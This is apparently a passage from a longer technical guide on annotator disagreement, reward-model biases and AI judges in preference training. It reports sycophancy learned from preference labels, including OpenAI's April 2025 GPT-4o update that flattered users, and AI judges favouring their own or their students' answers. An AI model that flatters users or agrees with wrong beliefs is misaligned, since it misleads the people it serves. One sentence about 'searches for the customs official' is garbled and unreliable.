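Dawid and Skene's method assumes that each item has one true label, so it treats a rater who consistently holds a minority view as error-prone. Aroyo and Welty (2015) argued that disagreement often reflects several legitimate meanings instead. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested this idea on natural language inference, in which raters decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They collected 50 labels for each of nearly 500 sentence pairs and concluded that the disagreements were more than noise. Plank (2022) uses the term "human label variation" for cases where people give the same item different but plausible labels.

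If that is right, a developer should often estimate the share of people who would choose each label. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) aims to estimate this distribution and distinguishes it from the single hidden label that Dawid and Skene tried to infer. But raw labels also include misclicks and misreadings, so it would be a mistake to treat every label as a viewpoint.

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) separated mistakes from disagreement by asking annotators for reasons. Four annotators labeled 500 sentence pairs and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label they chose. At least a month later, they saw all the explanations for each pair, without names, and judged whether each one made sense. The researchers counted a label as an error if every annotator who had chosen it rejected their own explanation.

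For one pair, four annotators judged whether newspaper preprints "can cost as much as $5", given that the price might be as low as 5 or 6 cents. Two answered that the text doesn't settle the question because it gives only a low price. The third answered that the $5 claim follows from the text, and the fourth that the text contradicts it. The third and fourth later rejected their own explanations, although two of the other annotators accepted the fourth's.

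The second round exposed at least one error of this kind on 37.6% of items. Much disagreement remained, though: the average number of different labels per item fell only from 1.76 to 1.50, and chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50. Agreement reached 0.69 when the researchers kept only explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted, but discarding unpopular explanations tends to raise agreement whether or not they are wrong.

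So both sides are partly right, although the 37.6% probably overstates the error rate in ordinary data, because the items came from a collection chosen for disagreement. A good argument may also have persuaded some annotators to change their minds even though they hadn't made a mistake the first time. The method is slow, too. The two rounds took each of the four annotators about 41 hours, or roughly 20 minutes per item for all four combined. Most developers could do this for a sample, but not for a whole training set.

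Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed the same data and found that the apparent cause of errors depends on how errors are defined. When they compared labels with the consensus, errors depended mainly on the item, and ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error, though part of that link arises because they identified ambiguous items from the labels themselves. When they compared labels with each annotator's own later judgment, errors depended almost entirely on the annotator. The first result suggests rewriting unclear items and the second suggests training or replacing annotators, though four annotators are too few to estimate the differences between them well.

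They also propose testing whether a task has one true label by checking which labels raters accept from one another. If acceptance depends mostly on the item, it is reasonable to assume a single true label. If it depends on the rater, or if certain pairs of raters keep accepting each other's labels, the task probably has several defensible answers.

### Pooling people who want different things

Developers usually train one reward model on preference data, even when the raters disagreed. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the rater's income or the instructions they received. They prove that with unlimited data, and with all pairs compared equally often, a standard reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting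 rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average.

The resulting ranking may not match any individual rater's. Suppose raters compare three responses to a slightly risky question: a plain answer, an answer with a warning, and a refusal. 55% of the raters prefer them in that order. The other 45% like the answer with a warning best, then the refusal, then the plain answer.

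| Response | Wins against the plain answer | Wins against the answer with a warning | Wins against the refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Answer with a warning | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Refusal | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

The reward model ranks the answer with a warning first, the plain answer second and the refusal last, an order that no rater holds. Most raters prefer the plain answer to the one with a warning, but the one with a warning wins because every rater prefers it to the refusal. Without refusals in the comparisons, the plain answer would have come first. The 55% of raters who prefer the plain answer could also give it the highest average by falsely claiming to prefer a refusal to an answer with a warning. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count is known to reward this kind of misreporting.

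Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' preferences. Most of the customers have high incomes and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which are US aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which harms the poorer students far more than it benefits the others. The researchers prove that no deterministic method using only comparisons can always recover even the ranking by average benefit. A developer who wants that ranking has to ask raters how strongly they feel, or find out who they are.

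Pooling is much safer when the hidden influences behave like random error. If they are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, the reward model generally ranks responses by their average value to raters, as intended.

To find out whether labels conflict because of mistakes or disagreement, developers can train a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response. In one test, the model was trained on an Anthropic dataset in which some labels record which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The responses explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model learned only from the helpfulness labels and 77% when it learned only from the harmlessness labels, but only 53% when it learned from both. The drop showed that the dataset mixed two criteria, even though the model was never told which criterion applied to which label. Recording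 the criterion with each label is simpler, but raters may not know that they interpret an instruction differently.

### Removing inconsistent raters

Some labels may not reflect any preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a rater who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They argue that developers should check whether raters have stable preferences before deciding how to combine those preferences.

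Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of filtering on data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They called raters inconsistent if their scores varied a lot within a theme, such as privacy, compared with how much they varied across randomly chosen prompts. The less consistent half rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half, which random error around a shared view would not explain.

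The researchers then repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful. Their abstract reports that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority label on 18.6% of prompts. But according to the appendix, drawing only from the more consistent half of raters flipped 17 of the 150 labels, or 11.3%, compared with drawing from all raters. Drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. The abstract's figure seems to add the two together, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. Even 11.3% is a lot, although Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts, whose labels flip most easily.

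It is also unclear whether the filter removes mistakes. A theme can contain both mild and serious prompts, so a rater who scores a mild privacy question 10 and a dangerous one 90 may look inconsistent by this measure, while one who scores every privacy question 80 looks consistent. The filter could therefore favour people who react to the topic over people who read the details. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better reward models.

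The main objection to filtering is that it can remove minority views along with mistakes. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ones. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that demographics, politics and personality barely predict which raters are inconsistent, so their filter probably doesn't exclude a particular social group. But it does disproportionately exclude permissive raters. If the labels are meant to reflect what the public considers harmful, excluding these raters introduces bias unless their answers are mistakes.

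Removing raters who often disagree with the majority penalises dissent directly. It is fairer to repeat some earlier questions and check whether each rater answers them the same way, because someone with an unusual but stable view will pass. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and collecting 15–20 repeats per person. In their example, repeating 5% of items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

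Twenty repeated items are enough to catch people who answer at random, but not to rank careful raters. On a two-way choice, a rater with a 10% random error rate will give the same answer to a repeated item about 82% of the time, and one with a 5% rate about 90% of the time, a gap too small to detect with so few repeats. A rater who always picks the longer response will match their earlier answer every time, because repeats only reveal random error. Developers can keep the labels that a filter would remove, find the items where removing them changes the majority answer, and ask raters to explain their answers on those items.

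## Test a reward model for biases learned from its labels

A reward model is easier to check for bias than a rater. Developers can run it on thousands of responses that differ only in length and measure how much the extra length raises the score.

### How a habit becomes points

Training fits a reward model by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss. For one labeled pair, the loss is:

loss = −ln P(preferred response wins) = ln(1 + e^−(score of preferred − score of rejected))

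It is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and falls towards zero as the preferred response's score rises above the other's. To see what this does with a bias, suppose the score has two parts:

score = quality + w × length in hundreds of words

Raters compare pairs of equally good responses, one of which is 100 words longer, and pick the longer one 60% of the time. Quality cancels out, so the score gap is simply w. If p is the predicted chance that the longer response wins, 1 / (1 + e^−w), then:

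average loss = −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p)

The loss is lowest when p is 60%, which makes w equal to ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Giving points for length lowers the loss only slightly, from 0.693 to 0.673, but nothing in these labels offsets that reduction.

| Labeled pairs | 95% range for the fitted w |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 to 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.28 to 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 to 0.45 |
| 100,000 | 0.39 to 0.42 |

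With 100 pairs, the weight on length is barely distinguishable from zero. With 100,000, the reward model has learned the raters' bias almost exactly.

At 0.41 points per hundred words, 300 words of padding add 1.2 points to a response's score. That is enough to tie with a shorter response that raters would prefer 77% of the time if the lengths were equal. The raters never compared responses that differed by 300 words, but the reward model's weight on length is constant, so it applies to those differences too.

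Random errors in the same labels shrink the weights on quality and length together, so the bias remains. Suppose a response that is one unit better wins 80% of the time at equal length, which means a unit of quality adds 1.39 points. If raters also flip 20% of all labels at random, the weights fall to 0.75 points per unit of quality and 0.24 points per hundred words. About 340 extra words made up for one unit of quality before the flips, and about 310 do afterwards.

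Real labels favour longer responses. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, examined about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two models. The preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160. Longer answers are often more complete, so this difference alone doesn't prove the voters were biased. But a reward model trained on these votes could still learn to give answers higher scores just for being longer.

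### How much random noise preference training can take

An early attempt to measure the effect of noisy preferences came from Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They first collected published noise rates, including these:

| Source of the labels | Task | Labels that disagree with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | MT-Bench (chat questions) | 19–37% |
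| AI feedback | MT-Bench | 15–34% |
| AI feedback | Summaries of Reddit posts | 22% |
| Reward models | Summaries of Reddit posts | 21–27% |
| Reward models | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | 36–37% |

The reference might be an expert's choice, so these rates mix careless mistakes with honest disagreement and bias. A developer can't tell from the rates which of the three to fix.

Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as a substitute for the true reward and added known amounts of noise to its preferences. They then trained a small language model with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of noise lowered the trained model's win rate against the model before DPO by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points.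 At 45% noise, the trained model still won more than half the time.

That pattern roughly matches the 1 − 2η formula. Raising the noise from 10% to 20% removes a quarter of the remaining signal, and raising it from 40% to 50% removes all of it.

Gao and colleagues also conclude that the rate of noise matters but the type does not. This holds for the three types they tested: random flips, flips that are more likely when two responses are close in quality, and random errors added to each score. But they didn't test biases such as favouring long answers or bold text, because in all three types the chance of an error depends only on the true rewards.

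Filtering out pairs with a narrow quality gap helped against the second and third types, even when it removed over half the data. It didn't help against uniform flips, which are just as common among clear-cut pairs as among close ones. The filter measured the quality gap with the same model that stood in for the true reward, and a real developer doesn't have access to the true reward.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, supply a theory. They assume that the model's internal representations of the examples form two clusters, one for each answer that could be preferred, and that each label flips with probability ε. If the clusters are tight and far apart, the trained model ranks almost every new pair correctly until ε gets close to one half. For looser clusters, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to:

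1 / (γ² (1 − 2ε)²)

Here γ measures how tight the clusters are. The second factor raised the number of searches for the customs official. Im and Li also tested the prediction on Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta language model, using statements that express a particular attitude. Accuracy fell sooner on "desire to remove safety precautions", where the clusters were 5 units apart, than on "willingness to make acausal trades", where they were 18 apart.

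They expect the theorem to hold for uneven noise too, with ε set to the average flip rate. That seems safe only if the variation in flip rate is unrelated to the examples' content. The two sets of 10,000 preference pairs described earlier had the same average flip rate, but only one produced a preference for length.

### What less than 1% of biased labels can do

To test the effect of biased labels, Zhang and colleagues removed every response with bold text or lists from a preference dataset, then added a small number of matched pairs. Each pair contained a response with one of these formats and the same response with that format removed. They always labeled the formatted version as preferred. They then trained a reward model on the mixture and tested it on 200 other matched pairs per format. An unbiased model would pick the formatted version about half the time.

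| Biased pairs added | Picks bold | Picks lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |

By comparison, flipping 0.7% of labels at random would leave 98.6% of the signal. So few biased pairs were probably enough because the format was the only feature of those pairs that could explain their labels, and because the rest of the data had no formatted responses to offset them. In an ordinary dataset, where some formatted responses lose, it would presumably take more biased pairs.

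The researchers then used the biased reward models to select responses and to train policies. In best-of-n selection, the policy generates n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. With a reward model biased towards bold text and lists, raising n from 1 to 256 increased the share of responses with bold text from 43% to 52% and the share with lists from 57% to 64%. This policy already used both formats heavily, so the researchers ran the training experiments on a policy that almost never used bold.

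| Training method | Responses with bold | Responses with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27% |
| DPO on one batch of responses | 4% | 45% |
| DPO in three rounds | 27% | 56% |
| PPO (a reinforcement learning algorithm) | 23% | 47% |

The two DPO runs used the same number of prompts. In the second run, the updated policy wrote new responses for the reward model to score in each round. Once the policy used bold more often, the reward model had more responses with bold text to pick from, and the next round reinforced them again. A developer who tests a reward model only on responses from the original policy would therefore underestimate how strong the bias can become.

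Meanwhile, the policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a popular benchmark, rose from 10% to 33% over the three rounds. Zhang and colleagues found that the benchmark's judge, GPT-4, also favours bold text and lists. Some of the improvement was probably real, but the score can't show how much.

### The reward for agreeing

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users when they ought to be corrected. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) traced part of it to preference labels. The researchers described responses in an Anthropic dataset by their features and used logistic regression to find which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the strongest predictors, all else being equal. Truthfulness also made raters more likely to prefer a response.

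But agreeing with users isn't always a fault, because they are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model judge whether users' claims were valid and how strongly each response endorsed them. For each dataset, they took the share of pairs in which the preferred response agreed with the user more than the other response did, and subtracted the share in which it agreed less.

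| User's claim | Anthropic HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

*Gaps in percentage points*

Overall, the preference for agreement is modest, and much of it concerns claims that deserve agreement, which weakens the simple explanation that people reward flattery. Training on this data is still risky because a reward model can learn to score agreement highly in general, even when the user is wrong. Chatbot Arena voters also favoured agreement most strongly on invalid moral claims, where it does the most damage.

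*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when labels produce such a reward. Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one matter. Each comparison has a probability p that raters prefer the agreeing response, which corresponds to log-odds of ln(p / (1 − p)). If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' preferences, the average of these log-odds is the average number of points that agreement earns.

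This average can favour one kind of response while most of the raters' choices favour the other. Suppose ten equally common agreeing responses each compete with the same correction. Nine win 60% of the time, which gives each a score of +0.41 points, and the tenth wins 1% of the time, which gives it −4.60. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall but averages −0.09 points. Light optimisation would make the policy slightly less sycophantic, but heavy optimisation would make it more sycophantic because it would concentrate on the nine popular responses.

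To test real reward models, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The responses that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Best-of-n selection made sycophancy more common on those prompts as n grew, and less common on the others. An average over all prompts could easily have hidden the increase.

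They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answer, since people who hold a mistaken belief will tend to prefer answers consistent with it. ChatGPT's thumbs-up button collects ratings this way.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. By that Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

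OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes to GPT‑4o that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that isolated the ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown.

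How the tests failed is better documented. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial liked the model, but the trial relied on metrics such as thumbs-up ratings, which shared the bias of the new reward signal. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the evaluation and trial results were positive.

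### Biases that were never in the labels

Reward models also have biases that predate their training on labels, because developers usually build them from a language model already trained on a huge amount of text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love".

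To rule out differences in the labels as the cause of the gap, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on both base models with identical preference data. With 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. It took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to largely remove the gap, and a third base model, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000. The researchers trained only small models and tested one-word answers, so it's unclear how much the gap would affect a full response. But the result means a developer with perfectly balanced labels still has to test the reward model.

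### Matched pairs and score gaps

The matched pairs that revealed the planted biases can also test finished reward models. Zhang and colleagues ran the test on several public reward models and on GPT-4 Turbo as an AI judge. The table gives the share of pairs in which each model favoured the version with the feature, counting ties as half.

| | Bold | Lists | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
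| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 28% |

With 200 pairs, an unbiased model would score between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time. So the 57.5% score for bold, measured before any biased pairs were added, is weak evidence of bias. FsfairX's 15% for emojis is strong evidence of a bias against them.

A win rate doesn't show how large a bias is. If bold text adds 0.01 points to every response, the bold version wins every time, but the effect on training will usually be tiny. If another feature adds 3 points to half the responses and takes 1 point from the rest, its win rate is 50%, but it earns a point on average. Developers should therefore also report the average score gap:

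average score gap = mean of (score with the feature − score without it)

A gap of 0.5 points is small if scores for responses to the same prompt typically vary by 5 points and large if they vary by 0.5. This spread matters especially in GRPO, which divides by it.

For some matched pairs, the score gap should not be zero. For example, an answer that corrects a user's mistake should score higher than one that endorses it. Matched pairs are also hard to make for some features. Removing a list may make instructions harder to follow, and adding 100 words without adding information takes care.

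### Regression on features

Matched pairs test one feature at a time. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, estimated the effects of many features at once by fitting a regression to a reward model's scores:

reward = constant for the prompt + β₁ × feature₁ + β₂ × feature₂ + … + error

Each feature is 1 if the response has it and 0 if not. Its β, called the feature imprint, is the number of points the feature adds to the score when the other listed features stay the same. The constant accounts for anything about the prompt that raises or lowers the scores of all its responses.

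GPT-4 Turbo labeled responses from 160,800 Anthropic preference pairs for 19 features. Two features, helpfulness and harmlessness, were targets, and the other 17 were "spoilers" that the reward model might learn by accident. Revel and colleagues compared a reward model trained on this dataset with an earlier version that had not been trained on it. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to +2.09, as the developers would have wanted. The imprint of eloquence, a spoiler, fell from +1.40 to +0.81, but the trained model still rewarded it.

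A second metric, alignment resistance, is the share of training pairs in which the reward model scores the rejected response higher. It was 26%, including 8% that the earlier version had ranked correctly. Excluding the 73% of pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo had no preference, it agreed with the human label in 34% of the pairs that both versions of the reward model got wrong, compared with 86% of the pairs that both got right. Some of the apparent failures may therefore be pairs in which the label is wrong and the reward model's ranking is right. But GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model could also share a bias, and only a careful human review of those pairs would show which explanation is correct.

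The third metric tests robustness to rewriting. A language model reworded 1% of the pairs while trying to preserve their meaning, and the share that the reward model ranked correctly fell from 74% to 71%. When the preferred response became less positive in tone, the odds of a new error rose by 13%.

Regression can mislead when features occur together. If long responses also tend to contain more examples, and nobody has listed examples as a feature, the regression will attribute the examples' effect to length. It makes sense to use regression to find suspicious features and then test them with matched pairs. Developers can also run the regression on the labels, as the 2023 sycophancy study did. If a feature raises the reward model's score but doesn't predict the raters' choices, the bias may have come from the base model, and collecting better labels may not be the quickest way to fix it.

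Both tests need results by subgroup. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preference for agreement rose from 8 points in low-stakes conversations to 16 in high-stakes ones in Chatbot Arena, but fell from 13 to 3 in Anthropic's data. A developer who looked at only the overall figures, about 9 and 11, would think the two datasets were much the same. Each subgroup also needs enough examples. With 200 matched pairs split evenly between ten topics, even an unbiased reward model could easily score 30% or 70% on one of them by chance.

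### Features nobody thought to vary

All these tests start with a list of features, so a reward model can pass every one while rewarding something that isn't on the list. OffsetBias trained FsfairX further to remove several known biases, but formatting was not among them. The new model still favoured bold text in 77.5% of matched pairs, and its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%. Revel and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no systematic way to find spoilers. One of OpenAI's rewards turned out to give extra points for mentioning creatures, which few people would have thought to check.

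Scoring the whole vocabulary, as Christian and colleagues did, avoids guessing which words matter, but it is only practical for very short answers. For longer ones, developers can read the responses that best-of-n selection picks from several hundred candidates alongside responses picked at random. Anything the reward model strongly favours should be more common in the best-of-n set if the policy already produces it sometimes, but a reader still has to notice it.

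## Measure an AI judge before training on its verdicts

Most developers use an existing language model as their AI judge and only write a prompt for it. They have no preference labels to search for the source of a bias, so they have to infer the judge's errors from its verdicts.

### The case for AI judges

In 2022, *Constitutional AI* used AI feedback to label harmlessness, while people still labelled helpfulness. In 2023, Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google trained one model to summarise text with human feedback and another with AI feedback. About 70% of the time, people preferred each model's summaries to those of a model trained only on examples, and they liked the two equally. Zheng and colleagues found the same year that GPT-4 agreed with people's choices between chatbot answers over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes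 that this early work also reported biases related to a response's position and length, and a bias towards the judge's own answers.

AI judges cost far less than human raters and don't get tired. If a developer rewrites the criteria, a judge can rescore a million responses without people having to rate them all again.

Agreement with people varies a lot between judges, and bigger models don't always agree more. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters for judging. It agreed with human labels on 76.8% of one test set, compared with 72.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 64.8% for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. When they left out the training stage meant to reduce bias, agreement fell by only about one point, so agreement is a poor measure of bias, as the share of wrong labels was in the length example.

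### Order, length and tone

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested three judges for seven biases, with 500 items for each. To test for order bias, they showed each pair of responses in both orders and counted how often the verdict stayed the same. For the other biases in the table, the judge had to pick the right answer when the wrong one had the feature a biased judge would favor.

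| | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in both orders | 87.4% | 80.0% | 83.7% |
| Right answer, though the wrong one is longer | 94.0% | 95.0% | 76.4% |
| Right answer, though the wrong one sounds more confident | 99.0% | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| Right answer, though the wrong one has neater formatting | 97.6% | 95.2% | 91.2% |
| Right answer, though the wrong one cites invented authorities | 78.8% | 71.2% | 51.0% |

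The order of the responses can affect the verdict because position is part of the judge's input, and training may not have taught the judge to ignore it. Swapping the responses changed 13–20% of verdicts. Many of these were probably close calls. But Kohli studied nine AI judges and found that all of them leaned towards the response marked A on a preference task, even with a prompt meant to prevent this. Unless developers shuffle the order, as DeepSeek did, a policy whose responses always come first gets a bonus in every comparison.

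People's preference for long answers affects the data that judges learn from. Gemma chose the longer wrong solution to a school maths problem nearly a quarter of the time. Wrong answers that opened with confident phrases like "It is definitively established that" beat hesitant right ones in only 1–8% of cases. Invented citations misled the judge much more often, probably because citations usually accompany reliable claims and the judge couldn't look them up. When wrong answers included invented citations, Gemma did no better than chance.

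These error rates include an unknown share of ordinary mistakes, because Yin and colleagues don't report how often each judge picked the right answer without the added feature. The questions also had clear right answers. The bias could be larger on matters of taste, where a judge has less to weigh against a confident tone.

Some judges will even approve an empty response or one with no content, as Gupta and Joshi report.

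### A judge's own text, and its students'

In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that leading language models recognised their own answers and favoured them. According to a summary in *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), the bias was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own text, and fine-tuning could strengthen both. Another explanation, which doesn't require recognition, is that a model's own text is predictable to it. *Who Judges Matters* cites research linking self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. This would also help explain why judges favour other models that behave like them.

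Self-preference is hard to measure because a judge's own answer may be better. Even when its answer is wrong, the judge may pick it only because the question is too hard, and would then pick other models' wrong answers too. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controls for this by using models of similar ability as a baseline. On MATH500, a set of competition maths problems, the control removed about 99% of the measured self-preference, so earlier studies probably overstated the bias. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, 7 of 11 models still significantly preferred their own answers.

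*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how a judge ranks its own medical answer with how outside judges rank the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. Removing the rubric didn't weaken the effect. Revealing the models' names reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding them doesn't help much. The outside judges can be wrong too, so the comparison measures favouritism relative to other AI judges, not relative to the truth.

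If a judge accepts wrong answers it would have given itself more often than other wrong answers, its errors are systematic, whatever the cause. These errors matter most when the policy resembles the judge.

The resemblance can come from training data. Developers often train a small "student" model on answers written by a larger one, then use the larger model to judge the student. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favour their own students, and that the bias is stronger for smaller students and on some types of question. The bias is hard to detect, especially on subjective questions, because the judge and student are different models and comparing their names doesn't reveal the connection.

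Comparing verdicts from two judges can reveal a judge's bias towards the student model it trained. Suppose models A and B each train a student, and then both judge the same comparisons between the two students. Judge A picks its own student in 60% of comparisons, but judge B picks A's student in only 45%. At least one judge is wrong, and a developer who had used only judge A would have seen a clear win for A's student. This method won't reveal a bias that both judges share, such as a preference for long answers.

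### Why a panel of judges adds little

One remedy is to let several judges vote, ideally from different companies. Kohli tested nine judges from seven companies, and each judge labeled 1,000 items from each of four datasets. Three of the datasets test inference from short texts, and the right answer for each item is the majority of 100 human labels. The fourth, RewardBench, tests whether a judge can pick the better of two responses and has fixed answers. Kohli also calculated how accurate a majority vote would have been if every judge had kept its own error rates but made its mistakes independently of the others.

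| Dataset | Majority vote if independent | Actual majority vote | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 94.0% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 91.7% | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 96.3% | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 99.5% | 92.7% | 95.5% |

By the formula used for correlated human raters, the nine judges' votes on MNLI were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and five judges' votes were equivalent to 1.96. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. A developer who keeps only unanimous labels would therefore still train on many shared mistakes.

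Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a panel with one judge from each of the seven companies was worth only 1.93 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

Ambiguous items probably explain some of the correlation, since the judges may share a defensible reading of them rather than a mistake. But the panel was still worth only 2.67 independent votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, and about two on RewardBench.

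More sophisticated ways of combining the judges' votes didn't fix the panel's errors either. Dawid and Skene's method, which assumes independent errors, lowered accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7%. *CARE* instead models influences that the judges share, such as a bias toward long answers. Kohli reports that it reduced aggregation error by up to 25%, which is useful but leaves most of the error in place. The best single judge beat the panel on three of the four datasets, but a developer needs human labels to identify it.

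### Measure both error rates

The first step is to run every comparison in both orders and count a win only when the two verdicts agree. This doubles the cost of judging, but it's still the cheapest check because it needs no human labels.

The developer then draws a random sample of the policy's responses and asks people to label them without seeing the judge's verdicts. Suppose people mark 200 of 300 responses as right and 100 as wrong, and the judge accepts 180 of the right ones and 30 of the wrong ones. Its sensitivity, the share of right responses it accepts, is 0.9. Its specificity, the share of wrong responses it rejects, is 0.7. Sensitivity is one minus the false negative rate, and specificity is one minus the false positive rate, so J is 0.9 + 0.7 − 1, or 0.6.

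The sample has to come from the policy because a judge's error rates depend on which model's mistakes it is grading. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model, but only 17% of those from a strong one. They recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's outputs at the start and end of training. Breaking the sample down by length, format and tone will also show whether the errors follow a pattern, although splitting 100 wrong responses leaves few in each group.

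### Correct a pass rate

As with the noisy rewards earlier, the observed pass rate, q, is the false positive rate plus J times the true pass rate, p. Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With an observed pass rate of 70%, this is (0.7 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 67%. Other pass rates need a much larger correction:

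| Observed pass rate | Corrected pass rate |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 70% | 67% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 100% |

Suppose a judge passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. A policy with no right answers would still pass 30% of the time. If training raised true accuracy from 33% to 67%, the pass rate would rise from 50% to 70%, overstating the policy's accuracy but understating its improvement. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends correcting the pass rate for the judge's error rates and derives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in those error rates.

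That uncertainty is often large. If the judge scores 3,000 responses and accepts 70%, the usual margin of error is ±1.6 points. Once the calculation includes the uncertainty from the 300 human labels, the margin for the corrected 67% is ±7.3 points. The developer would have gotten a more precise estimate, with a margin of ±5.3 points, by ignoring the judge and reporting the share of right responses among those 300 labels.

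Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge does better than the human labels alone. A judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong responses has to be right at least 85% of the time, and more often when the true pass rate is far from 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark for the judge.

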